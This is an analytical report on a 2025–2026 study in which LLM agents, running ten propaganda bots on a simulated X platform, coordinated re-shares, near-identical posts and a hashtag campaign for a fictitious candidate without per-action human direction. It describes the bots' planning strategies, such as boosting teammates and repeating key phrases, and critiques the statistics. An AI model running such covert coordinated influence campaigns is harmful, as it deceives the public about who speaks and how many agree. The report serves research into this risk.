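# The USC study of AI bots that ran a simulated influence campaign without human direction

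## What the study is and what a reader needs to know first

In 2025 researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples Federico II and Northwestern University built a small imitation of the social media platform X and had an AI system run each of its fifty accounts. Ten of the accounts were propaganda bots instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other forty simulated ordinary users, half with political views that matched the campaign's message and half with opposing views. Once the researchers had written the instructions and started a run, no person told any account what to post, whom to follow or what to re-share. The ten bots mostly re-shared one another's posts and wrote very similar posts of their own. The hashtag spread to the simulated users, fastest among those who already agreed with the campaign.

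In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI agents can reproduce the coordination typical of real propaganda campaigns without human guidance. The researchers found it remarkable that bots given only the campaign's aim and their teammates' names coordinated almost as tightly as bots that also held a planning session every few rounds.

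### Authors and publication history

The paper has seven authors. Gian Marco Orlando, of Naples, and Jinyi Ye, a doctoral student in computer science at USC, contributed equally. Their co-authors are Valerio La Gatta of Northwestern, Vincenzo Moscato of Naples, and Mahdi Saeedi, Emilio Ferrara and Luca Luceri of USC. Luceri, a lead scientist at USC's Information Sciences Institute, advises Saeedi and co-advises Ye with Ferrara. The US National Science Foundation, DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense) and Italian public programmes helped fund the work.

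The paper combines simulation software from a 2024 project, whose authors included Orlando, La Gatta and Moscato, with measures of coordination from research on real campaigns, much of it by Luceri and Ferrara. Researchers already use these measures to look for coordinated accounts on live platforms, which makes the paper's comparison of its bots with real campaigns easier to check.

The study first appeared as a preprint in October 2025. In that version, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the simulation three times for each set-up. A language model's output varies from run to run even when the set-up stays the same, so three runs are weak evidence that one set-up produces more coordination than another. The published version has the same abstract but reports ten runs of each set-up and adds a larger simulation with 500 accounts, 100 of them operator bots (the accounts with the campaign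 task).

USC announced the findings on 11 March 2026 in Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*. Ballon quotes Luceri as saying that "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible", but also reports Luceri's caution that the study was only a simulation. Press coverage followed within days. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference, an academic meeting on internet research held in Dubai from 13 to 17 April 2026.

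In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to operate thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). That investigation concerned live accounts on platforms with real people. It is separate evidence from the USC simulation, though readers could easily confuse the two.

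### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion online. Orlando and colleagues call this an "information operation". In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, Filippo Menczer, who studies online manipulation at Indiana University, gives a slightly wider definition that also includes efforts to push a false narrative or change what people do. He names Russia, China, Iran and Israel among the states that have run such campaigns.

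The tactics are mostly simple. In synchronised posting, many accounts post at about the same time, so that a handful of operators looks like a burst of public interest. In hashtag flooding, they repeat a tag until the platform's software lists it as trending. A re-share ring is a group of accounts that share one another's posts to raise the counts that readers and ranking software use to judge popularity. Orlando and colleagues also mention coordinated reply attacks, in which a group fills the comments under an influential account's posts to affect how the audience reads them.

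All of these target both human readers and the recommendation system, the software that decides which posts appear in whose feed. Readers who see many apparently unconnected people holding the same view may conclude that the view is common. Recommendation systems often treat engagement as a sign that a post deserves a larger audience. A ring of fake accounts can supply that engagement and, if this works, the platform does much of the work of spreading the posts.

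An influence campaign doesn't have to make false statements. Misinformation is false content of any kind, and disinformation is false content that somebody spreads on purpose. A campaign may use either, but it can also push an opinion, a slogan or an accurate news item through accounts that pretend to be unrelated members of the public. The accounts then deceive people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. A group of researchers warned in *Science* in January 2026 about "synthetic consensus", an engineered illusion that everyone agrees. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) reports their argument that the danger is not confined to false content. The university's announcement of the USC study repeatedly refers to disinformation, but the operator bots had a candidate and a hashtag to promote, and they could run an influence operation without saying anything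 false.

### Scripted bots and AI agents

Automated accounts existed long before current AI. A traditional bot follows fixed instructions that a person wrote in advance. Ballon's examples include always re-sharing a particular account, replying with a particular hashtag, and posting a prewritten message. Ten such bots can look coordinated, but only because the programmer coordinated them. Their repeated text and patterned timing also tend to give them away. Real campaigns have usually mixed these bots with accounts that people operate by hand. In the research that Orlando and colleagues review, both kinds of account generally followed a script, with little sign of a strategy that adapted during the campaign.

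Large language models, AI systems trained on text to write and respond in ordinary language, first changed how bots' posts were written. A well-known case is fox8, a network of bots on X that was exposed when some of its posts included a language model's stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model". The developers of the bot-detection tool Botometer, writing in Stuff (2026), say that the fox8 accounts held realistic conversations with one another and with human users and re-shared posts, which got X's recommendation system to show their material more widely. They suspect that fox8 was only the visible part of a wider practice, since a more careful programmer would have filtered out the revealing posts.

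In an AI agent, the language model also selects the action. In the USC simulation, the surrounding software gives the model a description of the account it is playing, a record of what that account has done and how others responded, and a selection of posts from its feed. The model then selects whether to write something new, reply, re-share, follow someone or do nothing. The software carries out that action, updates the record and repeats the process. If bot 3 re-shares bot 7, that choice results from the model's processing of its instructions and feed, without anyone having to specify it.

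Someone running a campaign with scripted bots has to specify their behaviour, whereas agents need only a goal and perhaps a list of teammates. The agents can vary their wording and drop what gets no response, so the repetition that exposed older botnets should be less obvious. A person still writes the instructions, decides which actions are available and chooses the model. "Autonomous" in this literature means that no one picks the individual actions, even if the agents have quite detailed instructions about what those actions are for.

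### Simulating a society with language models

The USC team ran its bots in a simulation rather than on a real platform, where they would have been deceiving real people. It used agent-based modelling, in which a researcher programs many individual actors, lets them interact and watches what happens to the group. In the older form of the method, each actor follows a short rule. For example, a simulated user might re-share any post that three of its contacts have already re-shared. The researcher can then see whether a post dies out or spreads through the network, and how the result changes if the rule requires four contacts.

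Such models are useful because they can produce group patterns that no individual rule describes. These patterns are usually called *emergent*, which is the first word of the paper's title. A traffic jam is emergent because no driver follows a rule to form one. An army marching in step is not an example, since each soldier has orders to do so.

Generative agent-based modelling replaces the short rule with a language model. Each actor has a written persona, a memory and the ability to read and write ordinary text, so the simulated users can argue or change the subject, which they could not do under a three-contact rule. Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij at the University of Amsterdam used the method in 2025 to test whether changes to a social platform's design would prevent echo chambers. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, reports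 that they filled a platform with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried six changes, including a chronological feed and hidden follower counts. None worked well. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but brought extreme posts to the top.

An outside researcher can rarely get X to change its feed for an experiment, let alone run the same election campaign ten times with one detail changed. Both are possible in a simulation, which also provides a complete log of every post and every stated reason. The weakness is that the "public" is a language model writing what a person with a given profile might write. Törnberg conceded that the approach brings "all kind of biases and limitations", but maintained that it captures human behaviour more plausibly than earlier methods. In the USC study the same model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, played both the propagandists and their audience.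 Orlando and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat their numbers as comparisons between set-ups, not as estimates of what a real campaign would achieve. That restriction is sensible, but some public statements about the study go beyond it.

### The two claims

Orlando and colleagues make two claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The study's first claim is that the bots' coordination arose by itself. The researchers call their work the first systematic study of emergent coordination among AI agents in simulated influence campaigns. They criticize earlier simulations of colluding bots because these typically had coordination built in from the start. In their own experiment, they say, no human guided the agents' choice of actions or gave them explicit guidelines for coordinating. As evidence, they measured how densely the operator bots interacted, how similar their posts were, and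 how much they re-shared the same material.

A human started the campaign. The Washington Times (2026) reported in its first sentence that the agents operate without human direction "once a bad actor has set the goal". How much the initial instructions specified is open to dispute. If they already asked the bots to work together, high scores for working together are evidence that the model can follow instructions. That capability is real, and worrying in the wrong hands, but it is a less surprising finding than spontaneous organisation. Ten copies of one model with the same task will also produce similar posts and favour similar content even if they ignore each other, so some of what looks like coordination may be only similarity. Telling the two apart depends on what the researchers compared the operator bots with.

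The second claim is that the campaign worked on its audience, the forty simulated users. The study measured how many of them adopted the hashtag and how soon, how often they re-shared or answered the operator bots' posts, and how large a cascade (the tree of re-shares and replies that grows from a single post) each of those posts set off. These measurements track behaviour on the platform. They do not test whether a simulated user changed its opinion of the candidate, and a user who already supports a campaign can adopt its hashtag without having been persuaded of anything. Luceri's stated worry in the USC announcement is about "opinion manipulation and belief change", which hashtag counts cannot establish.

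The first claim could be true and the second false, because bots may organise themselves well but talk mainly to one another. A simulation is a reasonable way to test the first claim, since it contains the AI agents being studied. Testing the second requires the simulation to stand in for real people, and even evidence from real campaigns has not settled the question. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

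## How the simulated platform and its bots were built

The USC team adapted software from *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* by Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024). The original software imitated Twitter users discussing the 2020 US election. Each agent on the USC platform has a persona (a short written profile with a name, background and political leaning), a memory of its past activity, and an action policy that uses the persona, the memory and a feed of posts to make a decision.

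### One round of the simulation

The simulation runs in rounds, and at the start of each one the software assembles a prompt for each agent. The prompt contains the agent's persona, the re-shares and comments its earlier posts received, a record of its recent activity, and up to 100 recommended posts. The agent can then write a post, reply, re-share, like, follow another account or stay silent.

In the 2024 software, the model answers with a choice, a reason and the content. For example, an agent might choose to publish a post, give a wish to join the political debate as its reason, and supply the text. The USC researchers quote such reasons from their own logs. These reasons are also text generated by the model, so they may not accurately explain its choices.

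After all fifty agents have acted, the software adds the new follow links, counts the new re-shares and comments, and starts the next round. Ferraro and colleagues instead queried their agents one after another, so later agents could already see what earlier ones had posted.

It is unclear how much of each decision the model makes. In the main text of both versions, the agents select their own actions. But according to the preprint's appendix, Orlando and colleagues selected actions with a random number generator, using a threshold of 0.5, and used the model only to write the content. The published appendix keeps the threshold but omits the generator. The simplest reading is that something like a coin toss determines whether an agent posts, re-shares or follows in a given round, and the model chooses what to write and which post or account to pick. This does little to weaken the study's main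 measures of coordination, which are based on whose posts the bots re-shared and how similar their own posts were, but it makes the amount of activity poor evidence of strategy.

The researchers also leave the agents' memory largely unexplained, since the appendix they cite doesn't cover it. It probably resembles the memory in a later version of the same software, which Orlando, Russo and colleagues (2025) used in *Can Generative Agent-Based Modeling Replicate the Friendship Paradox in Social Media Simulations?* That version has a short-term store for recent posts and a long-term store for the most successful ones. It deletes a post from the short-term store with probability 1 − (p + r)/2, where p measures the post's popularity and r how recent it is. A post with p = 0.8 and r = 0.6 has a 30% chance of deletion, while an old post that nobody noticed is almost certain to be deleted. Posts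 with an engagement score above 0.5 move to the long-term store. An agent with this kind of memory keeps seeing its own successes, which could lead it to repeat them without planning to.

That project also had a "who to follow" step. The software compared the text of the agents' posts and suggested to each agent the ten accounts whose posts most resembled its own. If the USC platform kept this step, the software would have recommended the bots to one another even when they didn't know their teammates' names, because bots that promote the same hashtag write similar posts. A list of ten has room for all nine teammates. The USC team has published its code, so other researchers can check whether the platform kept this step.

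### The simulated users

The forty simulated users have profiles based on real people. Ferraro and colleagues started with more than 12 million election tweets from 1.1 million users, posted between June and December 2020. They removed accounts that Botometer flagged as bots and labelled 100 users, 73 as Republican and 27 as Democratic. They then used a language model to describe each user's character and interests from their original tweets, for example as an outspoken and critical supporter of Joe Biden.

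The USC team drew on the same election dataset and used these labels to form two groups of twenty users, one whose views matched the campaign's message and one whose views opposed it. According to Ballon, the candidate was fictitious, so the simulated users had opinions about the politics of 2020 but none about the person the bots were promoting.

Orlando and colleagues used 400 simulated users in their larger simulation but don't explain where they found enough profiles, since Ferraro and colleagues had labelled only 100.

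How a persona describes someone's politics can strongly affect a simulation. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from answers to a US election survey and placed 500 agents on a Twitter-like platform. They then deleted a few explicitly partisan statements about whom the person loved or hated, which party they belonged to and how they had voted, but kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal". The network split almost completely along party lines with the full personas, but links between the parties came close to the levels found in real Twitter networks once those statements were removed.

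The USC personas come from tweets about an election. People who post such tweets are likely to be more partisan than most, and the software repeats the persona to the model at every turn. Some of the difference between aligned and opposed users in the USC results may therefore come from how the personas describe their politics.

### A feed with room for everyone

Half of an agent's recommended posts come from accounts it follows, and the software draws the other half at random from accounts it doesn't. Orlando and colleagues designed this feed to imitate the main features of a real platform's recommendation system, but a limit of 100 posts has a very different effect in a simulation with fifty accounts than it would on a full-sized platform.

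If every account writes one new post each round, an agent has 100 places in its feed for the other accounts' 49 new posts. Even an agent that follows nobody has 50 random places, enough for all of them. Older posts may take up some of those places, but over 50 rounds the agent has up to 5,000 places, while the other accounts write at most 2,450 posts. If the coin toss keeps about half of the accounts from posting in any round, there is even more room.

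On X, posts from a new account with no followers can go unseen, and influence operations put much of their work into overcoming that. The operator bots had almost no such problem because they made up a fifth of the population. If all accounts posted equally often, at least a fifth of the random posts shown to a simulated user who followed no operator bots would be theirs. These random posts also exposed opposed users to the campaign, whether or not they had shown any interest in it. Ferraro and colleagues had tested a feed that matched posts to each agent's preferences, and found that it increased engagement and helped echo chambers form. With that kind of feed, it might be easier for a campaign to excite its supporters and harder to reach anyone else.

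The published description doesn't mention any ranking by popularity either. Without such ranking, a re-share ring loses much of its usual benefit. Re-sharing a teammate's post could put it in front of more followers and make it look popular to other agents, but it could not move the post higher in the random half of the feed. The study can therefore show that bots form re-share rings, but it is much weaker evidence of what such a ring would gain on X.

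The small population also limits what the study can measure among the bots. Each of the ten bots can link to nine others, so there are only 90 possible one-way links. Once most of those links exist, a better-organised team has little room to score higher. In the preprint, Orlando and colleagues acknowledged that this could hide differences between the more coordinated conditions, which is a reason for caution about their finding that knowing teammates' names worked almost as well as planning together.

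### The three conditions

The researchers ran the campaign under three conditions. In all of them, the operator bots had their own personas, the same task and a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

In Common Goal, the researchers gave each bot the campaign's aim but didn't identify the other accounts working on it. Any coordination had to come from the shared task and from what the bots saw on the platform.

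The Teammate Awareness condition also gave each operator bot the names of the other nine. Orlando and colleagues describe the conditions as differing only in the information available to the bots, although the Teammate Awareness prompt included an instruction to coordinate. The bots had no private channel in this condition. They could notice a teammate's posts and publicly reply to or re-share them.

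Collective Decision-Making kept the names and added a private planning session every five rounds. Before each session, the software gave the bots a summary of the previous five rounds, covering each bot's activity, the engagement the group had received and the bots' recent interactions with one another. Each of the ten bots then made three recommendations for the next rounds. A separate agent, the "IO Orchestrator", which never posted on the platform, grouped similar proposals, counted how many bots had made each one and ranked the five most popular, breaking ties by clarity and feasibility. All the bots received the resulting plan and could revise it at the next session.

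The procedure that the researchers call deliberation and voting is closer to a survey. The bots write their proposals independently, and a proposal wins because several bots suggested it. They don't argue over one another's ideas or cast a ballot. The session also gives the bots both a common plan and detailed figures on what has worked. If bots in this condition do better than bots that only know their teammates' names, the figures alone might explain it. A fourth condition, with the figures but no plan, would have separated the two effects.

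### Scale, model and cost

| | Preprint | Published, main simulation | Published, larger simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Operator bots | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 | 1 reported |
| Chance that an account gets a turn in a round | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The published paper reports ten runs, up from three in the preprint, but some of its results do not seem to have been updated. The table of hashtag adoption is identical in the two versions, including the standard deviations, although its caption refers to three runs in the preprint and ten in the published paper. The average numbers of re-shares and comments that the operator bots' posts received from simulated users are also unchanged, and one caption in the published appendix still refers to three runs. Most of the coordination figures changed slightly, as expected with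 seven more runs. The most likely explanation is that the hashtag and engagement figures still come from the original three runs.

The larger simulation partly addresses the problem of the crowded feed. With a 4% chance of a turn, about twenty accounts act in each round, and each account waits an average of 25 rounds between turns. If each active account writes one post, up to 500 new posts could appear during that wait. A feed of 100 would show the agent at most a fifth of them, so the bots had to compete for attention much more than in the main simulation. But operators still made up a fifth of all accounts, and Orlando and colleagues report only one set of figures for each condition, with no measure of how much results varied between runs.

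The larger simulation also changed three settings at the same time: the population, the number of rounds and the chance of acting. Two of the study's researchers, Ye and Ferrara, have since shown with other colleagues that such settings can matter a great deal (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*). They ran 100 agents on a simulated social network, using four different models and altering one setting at a time. Changing the agents' chance of acting in a round affected how much they interacted with like-minded accounts in all four models, and changing the length of their memory did so in three. The number of posts in the feed had only small effects, but the standard feed in that experiment held five posts, so this result is a poor guide to a feed of 100.

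When Ye and colleagues presented the same persona information as prose instead of a bullet list, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. The USC study measures coordination by whom agents re-share or answer. The platform's settings were the same in all three USC conditions, so comparing the conditions is fair, but no one has tested whether the same differences would appear with another memory, feed or style of persona.

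All the agents in the main experiments ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model released in December 2024. It has 70 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The researchers also tried three smaller models, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but these often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Running a campaign seems to need a more capable model than behaving like an ordinary user, which was all that agents in earlier versions of the software had to do. Those versions ran on a laptop's graphics processor, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

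Such models are now easy to obtain. Llama 3.3 is two years old and several generations behind. According to TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, a simulated campaign system called IO Factory has since worked with several newer open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2. A lack of model ability is therefore unlikely to hold back a campaign like the one the USC team simulated. The study's exact figures might change with another model, since it might choose different accounts to follow or re-share.

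A round of the simulation took about an hour on a machine with data-centre graphics processors, or a little over a minute per account. One run therefore takes 50 hours, and ten runs of each condition take 1,500 hours in total, about two months on one machine running continuously. Giving all 500 accounts a turn in every round of the larger simulation would have taken about four months per condition, which is why the researchers used the 4% chance. A real campaign would need much less computing, roughly twelve minutes per round on the same hardware, because it would have to run only the ten bots and not their audience.

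### What the platform left out

The simulated platform had no content moderation and never suspended an account. Orlando and colleagues list both as limitations, and add that operators made up a larger share of the population than they do in real campaigns. The campaign promoted a single hashtag. No real people used the platform, so nobody could get bored, log off or become suspicious of ten accounts that kept praising the same candidate. The feeds contained only what the agents wrote, whereas Michailidis and colleagues gave their agents news headlines to share.

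The lack of suspensions affects the bots' behaviour as well as their reach. An operator bot could re-share its teammates' posts in every round without risking suspension. On X, this could get all ten accounts removed. The bots had no reason to hide their connections, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned to do so.

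## What the bots did and how the simulated users responded

In all three conditions, the operator bots mostly re-shared one another. Under Common Goal, where no bot knew which accounts were its teammates, 83% of the bots' re-shares went to posts by other operators. The share was 96% under Teammate Awareness and 95% under Collective Decision-Making. Each bot had 49 other accounts to choose from, nine of them teammates. Choosing at random would have sent about 18% of its re-shares to the team, so most of the tendency to re-share teammates was present even under Common Goal.

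Replies and follows moved in the same direction from lower starting points.

| Share of the operator bots' actions directed at teammates | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Replies | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Follows | 27% | 35% | 35% |

The low figures for follows are a little misleading because a bot can re-share a teammate's posts many times but can follow that teammate only once. If a bot followed all nine teammates and 17 simulated users, only 35% of its follows would be of teammates.

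Replies changed the most. The bots sent 53% of their replies to simulated users under Common Goal, 36% under Teammate Awareness and 27% under Collective Decision-Making, in which they planned together. Replying is the most direct way for a campaign account to engage a member of the public. Orlando and colleagues report only percentages, so the bots could have sent simulated users just as many replies by replying more overall. That seems unlikely if a fixed chance threshold governed how often accounts replied, as the paper's appendix implies.

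### How dense the bots' network was

The researchers combined all re-shares and replies among the bots into one network, with a link from each bot to every other bot it re-shared or answered. Density is the share of possible links that exist. The ten bots could form 90 links, and their density was 0.75 (about 68 links) under Common Goal, 0.90 (81 links) under Teammate Awareness and 0.87 (about 78 links) under Collective Decision-Making. The corresponding densities among the forty simulated users were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45.

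Group size accounts for some of the gap between bots and users. A bot that makes 30 re-shares and replies within its team can easily reach all nine teammates, but a user who makes 30 among fellow users can reach at most 30 of the other 39. Group size doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because the team always had ten members.

Orlando and colleagues also report a clustering coefficient, which measures how often two accounts that both interact with a third also interact with each other. It was 0.87, 0.95 and 0.96 for the bots and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the users. The coefficient adds little to the density figures, because once most of the possible links exist, almost any three bots will all be linked to one another.

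Reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. In a six-point network described in *Complex Networks and Symmetry II* (Ruzzenenti, Garlaschelli and Basosi, 2010), four of the nine links belong to mutual pairs, so reciprocity is 4/9, or 0.44. The operator bots scored 0.56, 0.70 and 0.65, and the simulated users 0.41, 0.39 and 0.41. Orlando and colleagues conclude that ties became more mutual when the bots knew their teammates.

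That conclusion is doubtful, because reciprocity rises with network density even when nobody links back deliberately. Garlaschelli and Loffredo explain in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks* that if links form at random, the chance that any given link is returned equals the network's density. Raw reciprocity scores are therefore not comparable between networks of different density.

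The two sets of figures are also inconsistent. Ten bots form 45 pairs, so if there are 81 links, at least 36 pairs must be linked in both directions. Those pairs account for 72 of the 81 links, so reciprocity must be at least 0.89, but the reported figure is 0.70. For Common Goal, the minimum is 0.67 and the reported figure is 0.56. The researchers cannot have calculated both measures in the standard way from the same network.

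One possible explanation is that the reported density counts a pair as linked if either bot interacted with the other. A density of 0.90 would then mean that about 40 of the 45 pairs had some contact. If each bot links to each other bot with probability *p*, a pair has at least one link with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.90 when *p* is 0.68. The reciprocity expected by chance would be 0.50, 0.68 and 0.64 in the three conditions, close to the reported 0.56, 0.70 and 0.65. If so, more pairs of bots interacted when they had their teammates' names, but they reciprocated only about as often as expected by chance. Checking the published code should settle this.

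Orlando and colleagues ran no significance tests on the network measures, explaining that ten runs per condition are too few. They gave the same reason in the preprint, where it was correct because they had only three runs per condition. Elsewhere they use the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the values from two conditions together and checks whether one condition's values rank higher than chance would place them. With three runs each, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the conditions did not differ) cannot fall below 0.10, even if every run of one condition has a higher value than every run of the other. With ten runs each, the same separation gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

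A significance test on the ten-run data would probably have helped the researchers' case. If the spreads they publish are ordinary standard deviations across runs, the rise in density from 0.75 to 0.90 is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 0.90 and 0.87 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is no good reason to think that planning made the network less dense than names alone did.

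### Similar posts and shared re-shares

To compare the wording of posts, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average similarity between pairs of original posts was 0.86, 0.87 and 0.91 for the operator bots and 0.63, 0.64 and 0.61 for the simulated users.

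The large gap between bots and users is expected because all ten bots promoted the same candidate and hashtag, while the users were evenly divided. The gaps between conditions are much smaller. Common Goal and Teammate Awareness differ by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each. The researchers report this difference as significant at p < 0.001, but the Common Goal figure was 0.89 in the preprint, and adding seven runs moved it by three times as much.

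Such a small difference can produce such a small p-value because Orlando and colleagues ran the test on pairs of posts. If each bot wrote 25 posts in a run, the team of bots wrote 250, which make 31,125 pairs. Ten runs would give more than 300,000. The Mann–Whitney test treats these pairs as independent, but each post appears in 249 of them. One oddly worded post therefore lowers 249 similarity scores, and a run in which the bots settle early on a particular phrase raises thousands. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) proposes a correction for this problem in regression models and notes that many social science analyses ignore the problem.

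The simplest remedy would be to average each run and compare the ten averages from each condition. The difference between bots and users would surely remain statistically significant. The rise from 0.86 to 0.91 might well remain significant too, but the rise from 0.86 to 0.87 probably would not.

Co-retweet similarity measures how much two accounts re-share the same posts. The researchers listed the posts each bot re-shared, gave less weight to posts that many bots had re-shared, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists. Without the weighting, two bots that each re-shared 20 posts, six of them the same, would score 0.30. The operator bots averaged 0.27, 0.30 and 0.35 in the three conditions, while the simulated users averaged 0.11 in each.

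These tests also use pairs, 45 in each run and 450 in each condition, and every bot belongs to nine of the pairs in its run. The resulting overstatement is milder than for the posts. The comparison with users has a separate weakness because the bots took nearly all their re-shares from ten accounts' posts, whereas the users drew on a much larger pool. Two accounts that pick at random from a small pool will choose the same posts more often, so some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.30 would appear even if each bot preferred campaign posts and ignored what its teammates re-shared.

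The co-retweet score does not account for timing, so two bots that re-share the same post count as a match even if one does so in round 5 and the other in round 45. Orlando and colleagues describe higher scores as tighter synchronisation, but the scores only measure overlap in the posts the bots re-shared. This overlap is different from the synchronised bursts that researchers have documented in real campaigns.

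The team also used an automatic classifier to score the tone of the replies the bots sent one another, and found them more positive when the bots knew their teammates. Average positivity rose from 0.69 under Common Goal to 0.80 under Teammate Awareness and 0.82 under Collective Decision-Making, while the simulated users' average stayed at 0.64 or 0.65. Individual replies from the same run aren't independent either, but this rise is several times larger than the variation between runs.

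### The bots' stated reasons and plans

The researchers read the logs from Teammate Awareness and Collective Decision-Making to see what reasons the bots gave. Under Teammate Awareness, the bots often cited their teammates' actions and the engagement a post already had. One bot said it was re-sharing a post because the post was popular with several teammates. Another used the term "reinforcement strategy" for repeating an earlier message that had won some support. In the preprint, a third bot said it was re-sharing a post to support a teammate and show solidarity with users who held similar views.

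Orlando and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of social learning, in which the bots imitate whatever has worked for a teammate. The process needs no plan, because once two or three bots have re-shared a post, its count gives the next bot a reason to do the same, which raises the count further. The excerpts fit that account, but the researchers don't say how often the bots gave this kind of reason rather than others.

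In the planning sessions, the bots repeatedly proposed five strategies: boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping the campaign's message consistent, engaging receptive people outside the team, promoting one another's posts, and using the same key phrases. More specific proposals included pairing a bot that posted often with one that had an engaging style, and having each bot emphasise a different aspect of the shared message to make the posts less repetitive.

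Of this advice, the bots visibly followed only the parts about promoting teammates and repeating shared language. They also repeatedly recommended seeking out and answering people outside the team, but a smaller share of their replies went to outsiders under Collective Decision-Making than in any other condition. They proposed varying the message too, but by the text measure, posts were most alike in this condition.

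The researchers say that the five strategies closely mirror those of real influence operations. The resemblance is easy to see, but the researchers did not score the plans against documented campaigns, and most of the strategies would also appear in an ordinary marketing guide.

### The spread of the hashtag

The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts under Common Goal, 47% under Teammate Awareness and 54% under Collective Decision-Making. In the same order, it appeared in 40%, 44% and 47% of re-shares and in 20%, 20% and 23% of replies.

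Orlando and colleagues calculated these figures "for all posted tweets", which appears to include the bots' own, so they may not measure the users' response alone. If the bots wrote a fifth of all original posts and put the hashtag in every one, they would account for 20 percentage points of each total, and the users' own rates would be about 28%, 34% and 43%. Those rates are still high for a hashtag that no user had seen at the start.

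The increase between conditions is harder to interpret. If the bots used the tag in 60% of their posts under Common Goal and in all of them under Collective Decision-Making, that change alone would add eight of the twelve percentage points. Repeated recommendations in the planning sessions to use consistent language could easily have such an effect. Separate figures for bots and users would show how much each group contributed to the increase, but the paper doesn't give them.

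The researchers also did not test whether the rise from 42% to 54% was statistically significant. The Common Goal figure of 42% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, which is larger than the rise itself. If these figures come from only three runs, as seems likely, the rise is about the size of its standard error. Planning may have spread the hashtag further, but the numbers are also compatible with no effect.

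The researchers also plotted how many simulated users had adopted the hashtag by each round, counting users as adopters once they had written an original post with the tag or re-shared someone else's. The curves leave out the operators, so they are better evidence about the audience than the percentages above. According to Orlando and colleagues, aligned users adopted the tag faster when the bots knew their teammates, and they adopted it faster than opposed users in every condition. The researchers report no test of the differences between the curves.

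A single re-share is enough to make a user an adopter. In the preprint, the researchers explain that adopting the hashtag means taking part in the discussion around the campaign, not necessarily endorsing it. An opponent who used the hashtag in a post mocking the candidate would count the same as an enthusiastic supporter.

### Re-shares, replies and cascades

Simulated users re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average under Common Goal, 1.02 times under Teammate Awareness and 1.19 times under Collective Decision-Making. The researchers call this increase modest and give no standard deviations or significance tests for it.

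Users replied to the bots' posts at about the same rate in all three conditions, with averages of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 replies per post. They shared more of the posts when the bots were better informed, although the bots may not have caused the increase. The steady reply rate fits with the shift in the bots' own replies away from outsiders.

The bots received 25% of the users' re-shares under Common Goal and 32% under Collective Decision-Making, an increase of a little over a quarter. Re-shares per bot post rose more, by 59%. Unless the two figures come from different sets of runs, either the users re-shared more posts overall under Collective Decision-Making or the bots wrote fewer. Orlando and colleagues don't report how many posts the bots wrote, so the campaign's total reach may have grown less than the per-post figure suggests.

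The users' shares can be compared with what ten ordinary accounts would have received. For each simulated user, 10 of the 49 other accounts, or about 20%, were operators.

| Share of the simulated users' actions directed at operator bots | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| Replies | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Follows | 17% | 17% | 18% |

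The paper's diagrams don't show which group is acting, so determining the direction of these figures takes some inference. But if the direction were reversed, users would have interacted with one another far too rarely to produce the density reported for them.

Simulated users re-shared the bots' posts somewhat more often than if they had chosen accounts at random, but replied to the bots and followed them somewhat less. The comparison is rough because the one-fifth share expected by chance assumes that the bots posted about as often as other users. Even so, the simulated users were not strongly drawn to the campaign.

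A cascade's size is the number of posts in its tree of re-shares and replies, its depth is the length of the longest chain from the original post, and its breadth is the largest number of posts at any one level.

| Average cascade from an operator's post | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |
| Depth | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
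| Breadth | 2.70 | 3.04 | 3.19 |

Orlando and colleagues report that size and breadth were significantly greater in the two better-informed conditions (p < 0.05). In their text, they report a significant increase in depth only under Teammate Awareness, but in their table they mark it as significant in both conditions. They don't say whether the test compared individual posts or whole runs.

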